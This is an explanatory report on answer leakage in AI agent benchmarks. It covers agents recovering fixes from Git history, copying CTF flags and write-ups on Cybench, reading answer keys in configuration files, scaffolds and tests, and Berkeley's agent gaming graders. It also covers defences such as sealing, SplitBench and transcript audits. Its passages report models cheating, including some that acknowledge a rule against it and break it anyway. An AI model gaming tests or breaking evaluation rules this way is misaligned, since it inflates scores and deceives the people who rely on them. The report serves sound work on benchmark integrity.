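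Superconductor audited its own benchmark, which uses ten pull requests from the company's private codebase. In 49 of 339 attempts, the agent retrieved the original solution. It copied the solution in 32 of these and relied on it without copying in the other 17. After the benchmark was sealed, Rajendhran found no later commits in the transcripts of the new runs. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor's agent, fell from first place to eighth. Benchmarks built from private code therefore need the same protection if the history, or an account with access to it, comes with the task.

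Agents may search for an existing fix even when none is available. Gui gave a range of models 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, with three attempts at each. The agents had no network access, and Gui had removed all later commits. Nearly every model still tried to recover the fix. They typically began by trying to solve the task themselves, turned to the history when they got stuck, and then searched Git's raw storage and the rest of the disk. Gui found such attempts mostly on the hardest tasks, where a leaked fix would be most likely to change the result.

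Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since Liu and colleagues found later commits in most of their training datasets, and Poolside's model learned to exploit such commits during training. *SWE-Master* (2026) offers some further support. Its researchers blocked such commands throughout training, and the finished model scored slightly lower with them allowed than with them blocked, apparently because it had never learned to use the leaks well.

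Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling agents not to use online solutions or copy from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests, this made the behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

### What sealing costs

Some tasks stop working without the internet. Liu and colleagues found nine tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests need a live website, for instance to upload a file, so even the correct fix fails offline. They excluded these and eight others with different faults, leaving 483. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks for similar reasons and estimates that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points, so the loss of tasks seems less serious than the leaks.

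Blocking GitHub causes more trouble because the harness may need it. At Poolside, the software that set up the agent and graded its work also downloaded packages from GitHub. Some tests can't run offline. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork* and extract the moves. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for the list of moves.

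Sealing also makes the work less realistic. Programmers read earlier commits to learn why the code looks as it does, and they read the source code of their project's dependencies. The earlier commits stay available if only the later ones are removed, but not if the whole history is replaced with one commit. Adams and colleagues don't want to block the web entirely, because searching for context is part of what they want to measure.

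Repairs also take time to reach everyone. CAIS's images for SWE-bench Pro take up 2.3 terabytes, so evaluators have a reason to keep using the ones they already have. Cursor's images predated SWE-bench's repair, and CAIS warns that the official images in Harbor, a widely used test framework, may still be vulnerable. According to *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of an open coding model, the model's developers first reported 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. They corrected this to 76.2% after learning that their outdated images had exposed future commits.

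### OpenAI's objections to the same benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of problems that sealing the environment cannot fix. Its reviewers examined 138 tasks that o3 had often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. One test required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description.

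OpenAI's other reason was training contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the gold patch or specific wording from the description for some tasks, without access to the repository or the web.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because it had found less evidence of memorised answers there. It withdrew this advice in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had stopped using SWE-bench Pro in its index of coding agents in mid-June, after finding that some models copied fixes from the commit history.

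Leaks can help an agent more when the tests are faulty. If a hidden test requires a particular function name, an agent that has read the real fix will know it, while an agent that repairs the bug independently may fail. Some of the points that Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's strict harness may therefore be for bugs it repaired in a way that did not pass the tests.

OpenAI's human reviewers considered 34.1% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken. Tasks whose tests were mainly too lenient made up 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves about a quarter of the benchmark where a correct solution might fail. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, so it must have passed at least about half of the tasks in that quarter, even if it passed all the tasks outside it. Retrieved fixes could explain many of those passes, but so could memorised fixes, and some of the tasks may be easier than the reviewers thought.

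## Security challenges with published solutions

Many tests of hacking ability have the same weakness as SWE-bench, because they reuse problems that people have already solved in public. The most common format is capture the flag (CTF). The makers of a challenge hide a string, the flag, in a vulnerable system or an encrypted file, and players submit it to prove they have solved the challenge. After a competition, organisers and players post write-ups with step-by-step solutions, which often include the flag.

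If a write-up includes the flag, an agent can copy it and pass without attacking anything, since the grader only compares the submitted string with the correct one. If the write-up gives only the method, the agent still has to carry out the attack but doesn't have to work out how.

### The 40 challenges in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) gathers 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). In one challenge, the target is a website protected by one-time passwords. The agent receives the site's source code, where one file contains the login details and another has a bug that lets a visitor bypass the one-time password. The supplied code contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the live server to get the real one.

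Zhang and colleagues measured each challenge's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. These times ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the challenges in a single attempt, and no model solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

The benchmark uses competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that models are less likely to have trained on the solutions. But recent challenges can also have public solutions. All four organisers released detailed write-ups, and the benchmark includes a solution script for every task to confirm that it can be solved. The write-ups and scripts make the benchmark easier to check, but they also give agents more places to find an answer.

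At first, web access made little difference. Zhang and colleagues added a search tool to see whether knowledge from the internet would help. With three attempts per task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one more challenge than before and GPT-4o solved one fewer. In one of their examples, the agent used the tool for ordinary research, looking up how to communicate with a network service in Python.

### Why evaluators let agents go online

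CAISI's agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and human players also search the internet during competitions. The Inspect Evals version of *Cybench*, made for the open-source test framework that CAISI uses, offers one environment with unrestricted network access and another that can filter sites.

*CTFusion* measured the effect of search by giving an existing hacking agent, D-CIPHER, a search tool and a prompt that made it search first. The researchers tested it on 180 problems from NYU CTF Bench, which uses university-level competitions from 2017 to 2023. Averaged over three models, the share of problems solved rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 of 540 combinations of model and problem.

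The logs contained 71 cheating attempts. In 63 the agent copied a flag, and in 8 it used a write-up. If every attempt led to a solve, only 59 solves came without cheating, fewer than the 68 without the search tool. Cheating could therefore explain the whole gain. In one attempt, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which gave it access to every flag. A policy that blocks the web but allows package installation might not have stopped this.

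### Three estimates of cheating on Cybench

CAISI used AI reviewers, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, to search its old Cybench transcripts for solutions that came from the internet. It found three cases from GPT-5, one from o3, and none from nine other models. Hamin and Edelman report that these cases make up 0.3% of the logs, which implies roughly 1,300 logs in total. They treat that rate as a lower bound.

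In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues published Meerkat, an audit of several agent benchmarks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audit found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts, or 3.4%.

Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode then reported a far higher figure. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under three different prompts, producing 1,518 transcripts. When the prompt gave no instruction about cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never tried to cheat, and it also passed none of the tasks.

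Kouremetis and colleagues audited every transcript in four stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether it showed cheating, a program searched it for suspicious commands and queries, the judge reconsidered any disagreement, and a person settled what remained. They added the program because the judge tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They didn't measure the accuracy of the whole procedure separately.

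| Audit | Passes with cheating | Share of all attempts | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025 | 4 | 0.3% | Not given |
| Meerkat, April 2026 | 16 | Not given | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, July 2026, no rule | 78 | 15.4% | 37.1% |

### Why the estimates differ

Kouremetis and colleagues describe the earlier findings as cheating in 0.3% to 3.4% of transcripts, but CAISI measured cheating as a share of all attempts and Meerkat as a share of successful ones. If a quarter of CAISI's attempts succeeded, its 0.3% would be 1.2% of successful attempts. Dreadnode's rate is about 50 times CAISI's as a share of all attempts and 11 times Meerkat's as a share of successful ones.

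Kouremetis and colleagues say part of the gap arises because they counted failed attempts to cheat. That can't explain the 37.1%, which covers only passes. Failed attempts count only toward a separate measure, cheat propensity, which is the share of all attempts, passed or failed, that involved cheating. It was 33.0% without a rule.

The wider definition of cheating also has little effect on the share. Besides web searches, it includes looking for the flag or the grader's files on the agent's own test machine. Of the 167 attempts with cheating, 161 involved the web, so at most six of the 78 passes can have involved only local files. Without those six, the share would still be 34%.

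Dreadnode's audit counts searches by intent, which may matter more. It treats a search for a challenge's write-up as cheating even if the search returns nothing, whereas CAISI counted only solutions that resulted from cheating. Some of the 78 passes may therefore come from agents that searched for a write-up, found none, and then solved the challenge themselves.

The choice of tasks raised the figure too. Dreadnode used 23 tasks that it classed as medium difficulty, and on five of them every baseline pass involved cheating. Those five account for 40 of the 78 passes that involved cheating, and without them the share falls to 38 of 170, or 22%. The "medium" label is questionable for at least one of the five, Robust CBC, which took human teams almost 25 hours. An agent that can't solve a task has more reason to look for a write-up, so a set with many such tasks will show more cheating.

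Dreadnode's agents also had tools for searching the web and reading pages, while CAISI's had to reach websites through their coding tools. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't seem to apply to CAISI, which found it had never told agents not to look up Cybench flags or walkthroughs.

Finally, Dreadnode's study included newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while the most recent in CAISI's was GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model in both studies, and neither found that it had passed a task by cheating. The difference between generations may not be due to ability, since Dreadnode found no systematic relationship between a model's solve rate and its tendency to cheat. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating in its own security tests tried to cheat at least some of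 the time, also with no clear trend by capability.

Newer models, easier access to search, and counting by intent probably explain most of the remaining gap. No one has varied them one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Dreadnode's test of written rules

Kouremetis and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a written rule would stop the cheating. They ran each model once on each task under three conditions:

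- Baseline: the prompt did not mention cheating.
- Standard: the prompt told the agent to solve the challenge by exploiting the real vulnerability. It forbade reading the flag from the test's own files and searching the internet for the flag or solution.
- Severe: the prompt warned that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions in more detail, and said that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

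| Prompt | Attempts with cheating | All passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.0% | 210 | 132 | 78 |
| Standard | 18.6% | 204 | 174 | 30 |
| Severe | 8.5% | 185 | 174 | 11 |

The standard row covers 21 models because the researchers excluded Grok 4.20's run under that prompt, in which it ended most of its attempts almost immediately.

Under the severe prompt, some models stopped trying to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8, which had tried on 65% of tasks at baseline, more than any other model, made no attempts. Sixteen of the 22 models still tried at least once, and eight of them had passes that involved cheating. Grok 4.20 had three, Qwen3 Coder Next had two, and GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Qwen 3.6 Max, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one each. The prompt had little effect on Grok 4.20, which cheated on 44% of tasks, compared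 with 52% at baseline.

A few models cheated more after being told not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from one pass with cheating to two under the standard prompt, and Qwen3 Coder Next went from none to two under the severe prompt. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on 16 tasks under the standard prompt, up from 7, but on none under the severe prompt. In the blog version of the study, Kouremetis (2026) writes that the prompts backfired on four models, but the full paper treats the increases as compatible with chance.

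When a model didn't cheat on a task under either of two prompts, its result still changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. Two runs of the same model can therefore differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance. The overall fall in attempts with cheating, from 167 to 43, is much too large to be due to chance.

Web cheating fell from 161 attempts to 25, while looking for answers on the test machine rose from 15 to 20. The rule greatly reduced web searches for solutions but did not reduce the other shortcuts. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the change as a shift from one kind of cheating to the other and point out that seven models began searching the machine only under the severe prompt. But an increase of five among 506 attempts could easily be chance.

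The audit found eight cases in which a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it, seven under the severe prompt and one under the standard prompt. In one case, Qwen 3.6 Plus had to find two inputs for which a hash function gives the same output. After about 145 messages without success, it searched for the challenge, found a write-up and noted that it should not read it. About 80 messages later, it read the write-up and used the pair of inputs it found there. The pair came from published cryptography research. Because the audit allows searches for techniques, an agent that found the pair in the original research might not have broken the rule.

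### How many of the looked-up solutions were needed

Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the solve rate, which counts only passes without cheating. At baseline it averaged 26.1%, compared with an ordinary pass rate of 41.5%. They conclude that cheating inflated scores by up to five times. The inflation was greatest for GPT-5.4, which passed ten tasks, only two of them without cheating.

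The other two conditions suggest that this overstates the effect. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 solved nine tasks without cheating. Opus 4.8 solved eight without cheating at baseline and 20 under the standard prompt, one more than its baseline total including cheating. These models could evidently do most of the work themselves but had looked for shortcuts when the prompt didn't rule them out.

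Across all 22 models, passes without cheating rose from 132 at baseline to 174 under the severe prompt:

$$174 - 132 = 42, \qquad \frac{42}{78} = 54\%.$$

This suggests that models could have solved about half of the 78 tasks without cheating. The estimate assumes that the severe prompt affected only cheating, which may not be true of every model. Opus 4.8's clean passes fell from 20 under the standard prompt to 14 under the severe one, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. Perhaps the harsher wording also discouraged some legitimate steps.

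How much the models needed a write-up varied greatly by task. On the web challenge Frog-WAF, all six baseline passes involved cheating, but five of the six passes under the severe prompt did not. Three cryptography challenges, including Robust CBC, had 20 passes at baseline and four under the severe prompt, and all of these involved cheating. The models probably depended on the published solutions for these three challenges.

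Individual transcripts are less conclusive. Sonnet 4.6 spent over 200 messages trying to bypass the filter protecting a web server in the LockTalk challenge. It then searched for a write-up, found the missing trick and solved the challenge. Kouremetis and colleagues infer that it could not have solved the challenge without the write-up. This is likely, though it might have succeeded on another run. Opus 4.8 gave up much sooner in a reverse-engineering challenge from GlacierCTF 2023. After about 37 messages, it remarked that this was a known challenge, downloaded the organisers' write-ups and submitted the flag it found there. These write-ups are in a repository that Zhang and colleagues cite as a source for Cybench.

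This uncertainty also affects the scores that AI companies publish. Kouremetis and colleagues found that four of the seven companies whose models they tested evaluate hacking ability, and that none of the four reports checking its results for cheating. Anthropic reported near-perfect results for Opus 4.6 and called Cybench "saturated". In Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 tasks at baseline, 15 of them without cheating. Under the severe prompt, it passed 17 without cheating. The model clearly has much of the ability that its published score suggests, but without an audit, readers can't tell how much of a near-perfect score reflects that ability.

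### What a rule can and can't do

A written rule takes almost no effort to add and can still allow ordinary research. It also makes clear what the evaluator wants, which isn't obvious when the prompt supplies a search tool and no restrictions. Some of the fall in cheating may come from models that would have followed the rule from the start if anyone had stated it. CAISI recommends that prompts list all the rules an evaluator will enforce and no others, because a rule that is too broad also prevents legitimate work.

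*CTFusion* tested an instruction that was too broad to isolate the effect of memorised solutions. The instruction told D-CIPHER to rely on its own reasoning and not to use any knowledge from training or direct information about the task. Its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The paper attributes the drop to memorised solutions, but hacking requires prior knowledge, so a model that took the instruction literally would do worse even if it had memorised no solutions. This version of the agent also lacked the added search tool, so the result is little evidence about rules against searching.

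A rule against using published solutions leaves the write-ups just as easy to find, so the score depends partly on how well each model follows instructions. CAISI warns that such a test can measure willingness to ignore rules along with the intended skill. It advises evaluators to enforce their rules by discarding attempts that break them or marking those attempts as failures. This makes a rule more work than it seems, since someone has to check the transcripts.

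A rule also can't prevent accidental exposure. Dreadnode's judge accepts a search for a technique even if a write-up appears in the results, as long as the agent doesn't open it. But in the LockTalk attempt, an extract in the search results already showed the trick. An agent that saw the same extract during permitted research would get the answer without breaking the rule, and its pass would count as clean.

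Blocking web access works on every model, including those that don't follow instructions, but it also removes some legitimate help. Dreadnode did not run its tasks with the web blocked, so its results don't show how many of the 174 clean passes relied on that help.

Evaluators can avoid this trade-off by using challenges that have no write-ups yet. *CTFusion* enters agents in live competitions, where they can search freely. All the agents share one team account, and the software passes on only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the agents hardly affect the human players' rankings. But evaluators can't choose how hard a live competition will be, and they can't rerun it later under the same conditions, because by then the write-ups are online.

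## Answers left in the environment or supplied by the agent's own software

An agent without web access can still read an answer that is already on its machine. Benchmark makers sometimes leave one there by mistake, in a file or in a message that a tool returns. An agent's developers can also supply answers through the scaffold, so the model may have the solution before it takes its first step.

### Reference answers in readable files

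A grader needs the correct answers, so every benchmark has to store them. One convenient way is to keep each task's instructions, starting state and reference answer in a single configuration file. The agent needs only the instructions, but if the harness leaves the file where the agent can open it, the agent can also read the answer.

WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, exposed its reference answers to the agents being tested. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) list this flaw among the main weaknesses they found in ten agent benchmarks. They call it "answers shipped with the test" and apply the term to any solution the agent can reach while it runs, from a local file to a public download.

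Another of their examples is NetArena, a benchmark about computer networks. Its makers put all 5,000 questions and answers for one part of the test in the project's public code repository. An agent that can read a copy of the repository can look up the answer to its question. Removing the file from the test machine and blocking the network would keep the agent from reading it during the test, so the paper goes too far when it concludes that isolation can't help in such a case. However, later models could still learn the published answers in training.

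Hamin and Edelman report that agents at CAISI found a Cybench solution string in a task configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. They don't say how many attempts this affected.

Published answers can also leak offline. A harness that downloads GAIA's public questions also gets the answers and has to keep them from the agent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses the public sets of GAIA and AssistantBench. HAL's agents have web access, and in eight AssistantBench cases they found the correct answer on Hugging Face or arXiv.

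### What the Berkeley audit proved

In April 2026, a University of California, Berkeley team that included several people behind the ten-benchmark paper reported on an agent it had built to exploit benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent solved no tasks but still scored 73% on OSWorld, 98% on GAIA and about 100% on the other six benchmarks.

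The audit covered exposed answers on WebArena, through the readable configuration files, and on GAIA, through the published validation answers, but much of it concerned grader gaming. The ten-benchmark paper, from May, separates the two more clearly. It lists exposed answers as a major flaw in WebArena and in MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The major flaws in the other eight were different, such as graders that trusted test results the agent's own code could change.

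The audit proves that an agent could exploit these weaknesses, but not that any agent on the leaderboards did. The researchers built their agent to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, whereas a ranked agent might complete every WebArena task without opening a configuration file. The near-perfect score therefore can't be used to estimate how inflated the published WebArena scores are. It does show that the weakness can be exploited in practice, since the exploits, at least in the May paper, could use only information and actions available to an agent in an ordinary run.

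Wang and colleagues at Berkeley also tested repairs. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and their auditing program, BenchJack, then attacked it again. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer find a working exploit for WebArena or OSWorld, though a different attacker might still find one.

### Error messages and prompts that contain the fix

A tool can return the answer without the agent opening a file. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) reports this problem in an experiment on how agents recover from errors. The agent sent requests to a recipe service that enforced unusual rules, such as no coconut milk in French dishes and only certain certified flour brands for people with coeliac disease. When the service rejected a request, the agent could revise it and try again, up to five attempts.

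The experiment compared three kinds of error message: a generic notice that the request had failed, a plain-English explanation of which rule it had broken, and the same explanation with the exact change needed in machine-readable form. In an early version of the experiment, the plain explanations did about as well as the messages with the added fix, because the explanations already contained the fix, such as the name of the approved flour or the correct amount of an ingredient.

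Canedo rewrote the explanations, but the gap did not widen as expected. The prompt contained a second leak because the test software was copying the researchers' notes on each task into it, including the criteria for success. For one task, the notes specified that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream. The agent had therefore received the answer in every version of the experiment.

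With both leaks closed, the results were as follows, based on 30 attempts for each combination:

| Model | Generic error | Plain explanation | Explanation plus exact fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Adding the exact fix raised success by about 37 and 40 percentage points for the two Claude models, while the 13-point gain for GPT-4o mini could be due to chance. The leaks had hidden the effect the experiment was designed to measure. Canedo doesn't publish the earlier scores, so the size of the distortion is unknown. The corrected gap also depends on how the explanations are worded, since a vaguer explanation would make the added fix look more useful.

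The flour brand's name belonged in one condition but was a leak in the other two. A general search for suspicious text would miss this, because the evaluator has to know which information each condition should include. Canedo's audit script takes the correct values from the service's own code, along with a list of recognisable paraphrases, and reports an error if any of them appear anywhere in the task text that the model will see. It can't find wordings that nobody thought to list. Canedo thinks the risk is greatest when the same people write the task descriptions and decide what counts as correct, because their notes tend to mirror the grader's rules.

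### Agents whose software brings the answer

Answers can also leak through the agent's scaffold, because anything its developers put there can reach the model directly. Stein and colleagues described three such cases on two leaderboards in their Meerkat audit.

Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, read the test files in 415 of 429 transcripts (97%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Terminal-Bench* describes this version as having 89 tasks, each with a human-written solution and a set of tests. For some tasks, the tests contain the answer. For example, one task requires the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file, and the test includes the correct total. For other tasks, the tests show only how the grader will check the program, but this is still a large advantage because the agent can keep revising its work until it passes.

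In another case, some of the AGENTS.md instruction files used by ForgeCode's agent contained answer keys. Coding agents read these files for background on a project before they start work. ForgeCode's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 fell from 81.8% to about 71.7% when a clean scaffold replaced the original, a loss equal to about nine of the 89 tasks.

That drop may overstate the effect of the answer keys, because replacing the scaffold also removes any other advantages it had. In blog posts a few weeks before the audit, ForgeCode (2026) reported the same 81.8% with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed its results to fixing several types of agent failure. Some of the ten points may come from these fixes. Running ForgeCode's own scaffold without the answer keys would separate the two effects.

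The third case involved the top-ranked agent on HAL for USACO, a set of problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. For 107 of the 307 problems, the agent received the solution along with the problem. HAL's scaffold for USACO retrieves material from a memory, which may be how the solutions reached the agent. Kapoor and colleagues had checked HAL's transcripts for shortcuts, but only on other benchmarks.

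Kapoor and colleagues found a similar leak on tau-bench, in which the agent serves an airline's customers. They were using the few-shot agent scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. A few-shot prompt shows the model some worked examples, which should differ from the test questions. After spending about $1,000 on the runs, they discovered that the file of examples contained items from the test itself. They withdrew every result from this scaffold and kept testing the airline tasks with their own general-purpose scaffold. Any other team that used the same file would have had the same leak.

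### Why a scaffold leak affects every model

A leak through search depends on whether the model looks for an answer key, but an answer in the scaffold reaches every model that runs through it. A rule against cheating would not help, because the model sees the answer just by reading its instructions. It may not be able to tell that an example in its prompt is the question it is about to receive.

The leak also makes models look more alike. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the problems come with their solutions, that every model gets these right, and that they are no easier or harder than the rest. A model that would otherwise score $S$ then scores

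$$S' = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\,S.$$

With the USACO share, $\lambda = 107/307 = 0.35$, a model that would have scored 40% scores 61%, and one that would have scored 60% scores 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13. In practice, models differ in how readily they copy, so their ranking can also change. Comparisons between scaffolds are distorted more, because a scaffold that leaks answers can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one.

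ForgeCode scored the same with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which fits this pattern, but its developers would also expect that result from having made GPT-5.4 as reliable as Opus 4.6. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

### How the developers and leaderboards responded

The tau-bench case shows that this kind of leak can happen by accident. According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, QuantFlow claims that Pilot's leak was also accidental, and that it uploaded each task's test folder when it adapted its internal testing code for the official submission. The organisers removed Pilot from the leaderboard and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

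Stein and colleagues attribute ForgeCode's leak to the scaffold, but the organisers trace it to the internet. They say the agent begins each task by writing an AGENTS.md file, and that in multiple instances it downloaded the solution and put it there. If so, the scaffold only carried the answer from one step to the next, and blocking web access would have prevented the leak. A block would have made no difference if the answer keys came with the scaffold.

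This distinction also affects the penalty. Terminal-Bench calls it cheating when a submitter alters the benchmark to its agent's advantage or gives the agent information about specific tasks, whether or not the submitter meant to cheat. The organisers then remove the whole submission. If the model exploits a loophole, such as a solution on the internet, they call it reward hacking and score only that attempt as zero. They treated Pilot as cheating and ForgeCode as reward hacking, so ForgeCode stayed on the leaderboard with a lower score. As with the flagged BrowseComp answers, scoring every affected attempt as zero is probably too harsh.

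The organisers also describe a case separate from Meerkat's three, in which the program file of OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, contained encrypted solutions. They removed the agent, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

Under the new rules, developers must submit a transcript of every successful attempt, and an AI judge checks these for reward hacking. Developers can dispute its findings, and the organisers promised to publish the judge so that teams can check their own runs before submitting them. The check should catch answers that appear in a prompt or an instruction file. It may be less effective against answers inside the agent's program, because the transcript might show only that the agent went straight to the right solution.

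### Keeping the answers out of reach

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) removes the answer key and the grader's internal files from each task before the agent receives it, and runs the task in a sandbox from which the agent can't reach the benchmark's code. Some evaluators instead leave such files exposed and tell the agent not to open them, which the paper rejects because nothing forces an agent to obey.

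The checklist in the Berkeley paper likewise advises benchmark makers to run the grader outside the agent's container and keep reference answers off the agent's file system. It also recommends making test files read-only, which prevents tampering but doesn't stop the agent from reading answers in those files.

Moving the answers out of the agent's workspace doesn't always protect them, because the grader often has to run code that the agent wrote. In *WildRoadBench* (2026), a test of finding road damage in aerial images, the grader runs out of the agent's view, keeps the correct labels in private memory and returns only a score. But it runs the agent's submitted program in the same process that holds the labels. Unless something else separates them, the program could look up the labels and return them as its predictions. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites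 a real case of this kind from the evaluation organisation METR, in which a model retrieved an answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

Their own system, SplitBench, separates the agent's work, the test run and the judgement:

1. The agent works in one environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies the files it changed into a fresh environment with no network access.
2. A small program there, called the adapter, runs the agent's work on the test inputs and sends back the outputs.
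3. A separate program, called the Oracle, compares the outputs with the expected answers, which never enter either environment.

In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` returns every second letter. The test environment receives only the expression. Only the Oracle has the expected result, "ace", so the agent's code has to compute it instead of copying it from a file.

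Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, at a median cost of about $10 per task. The agents succeeded with 180 of 202 tasks. SplitBench and the original graders agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons on the same work.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass the converted tasks without solving them. In one version of this test, the attacker had only a description of SplitBench's design. In the other, it also had the grading code for each task, but not the expected answers. The model's safety filters stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the rest ended as follows:

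| Outcome | Design description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected by SplitBench | 117 | 126 |
| Passed because the original tests were too weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed by faking the required program | 0 | 3 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |

No attempt passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself, but one of the conversion errors exposed an answer. For a task about finding the best chess moves, the agent that wrote the Oracle's code had put the expected answer in a comment, where the attacker read it. A reviewing agent had approved the conversion. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review any conversion that has not been tested with such an attack, since a careful reader would have noticed the mistake.

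A simpler tool, the Rewardkit Worker, is already coming into use on Terminal-Bench. It runs the agent's code under a user account with few permissions, but the answers stay in the same container, protected only by file permissions, so a wrong setting could expose them. Each task's author also has to decide whether to use the tool. SplitBench provides stronger protection but can't grade some kinds of task, such as those that require the agent to leave a server running or reach a certain speed.

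Neither tool can stop developers from giving their agent answers they already have. The tests for Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE are public, so a scaffold could still include them, as Pilot's did, and the agent could copy the expected values into its work. Houlamy and colleagues conclude that a benchmark that needs to prevent this must not publish its test inputs.

However, keeping tests private makes their faults harder to find. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks for reasons unrelated to leaks, such as instructions that didn't match the tests. Many of the repairs began with reports from users, who could inspect the tasks because the benchmark was public. The changes raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1%.

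## Finding leaks by reading transcripts

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript of every successful attempt, but people can't read them all. An agent may use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens on a single task, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Auditors therefore have language models read the transcripts first, and people check some of the results.

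These reviewer models raise false alarms and miss leaks. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that contain a leak, and recall is the share of leaks that the reviewer flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a leak, and a reviewer flags 60 transcripts, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. An audit would overstate the number of leaks if it reported all 60 flagged transcripts and understate it if it reported only the 40 confirmed ones.

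### From a set of logs to a count

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such a reviewer, which it calls a scanner. The auditor first reads some transcripts by hand. Good candidates for reading are successes with suspiciously few steps, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. For rare behaviour, the auditor can begin with a broad scanner that flags any use of the internet, then have people sort the results and write a more precise definition.

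A scanner should quote the passage it relies on, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript. To find out what the scanner misses, the auditor also has to check some transcripts it did not flag.

A judge can also have high recall without detecting any faults. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, and some of the faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults. It couldn't have detected them, because it saw the same text as in the correct runs, which it flagged just as often. The paper recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct runs from the recall, which leaves zero here.

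The next step is to check how many of the shortcuts occurred in successful attempts. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* points out that if nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed attempts, they are not a major reason to think the score is too high.

An audit that finds nothing still has to say what it has ruled out. If a share $p$ of transcripts contain a leak and the reviewer catches a share $r$ of those, the chance of finding none in $n$ transcripts is

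$$(1 - p\,r)^{n}.$$

To rule out a leak rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, a reviewer must find no leaks in a sample large enough that, if the rate were 5%, the chance of finding none would be at most 5%. A reviewer who catches every leak needs 59 transcripts, one who catches 80% of leaks needs 74, and one who catches 50% needs 119. These numbers assume that transcripts are independent, which isn't quite true of repeated attempts at the same task.

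### CAISI's search of its own logs

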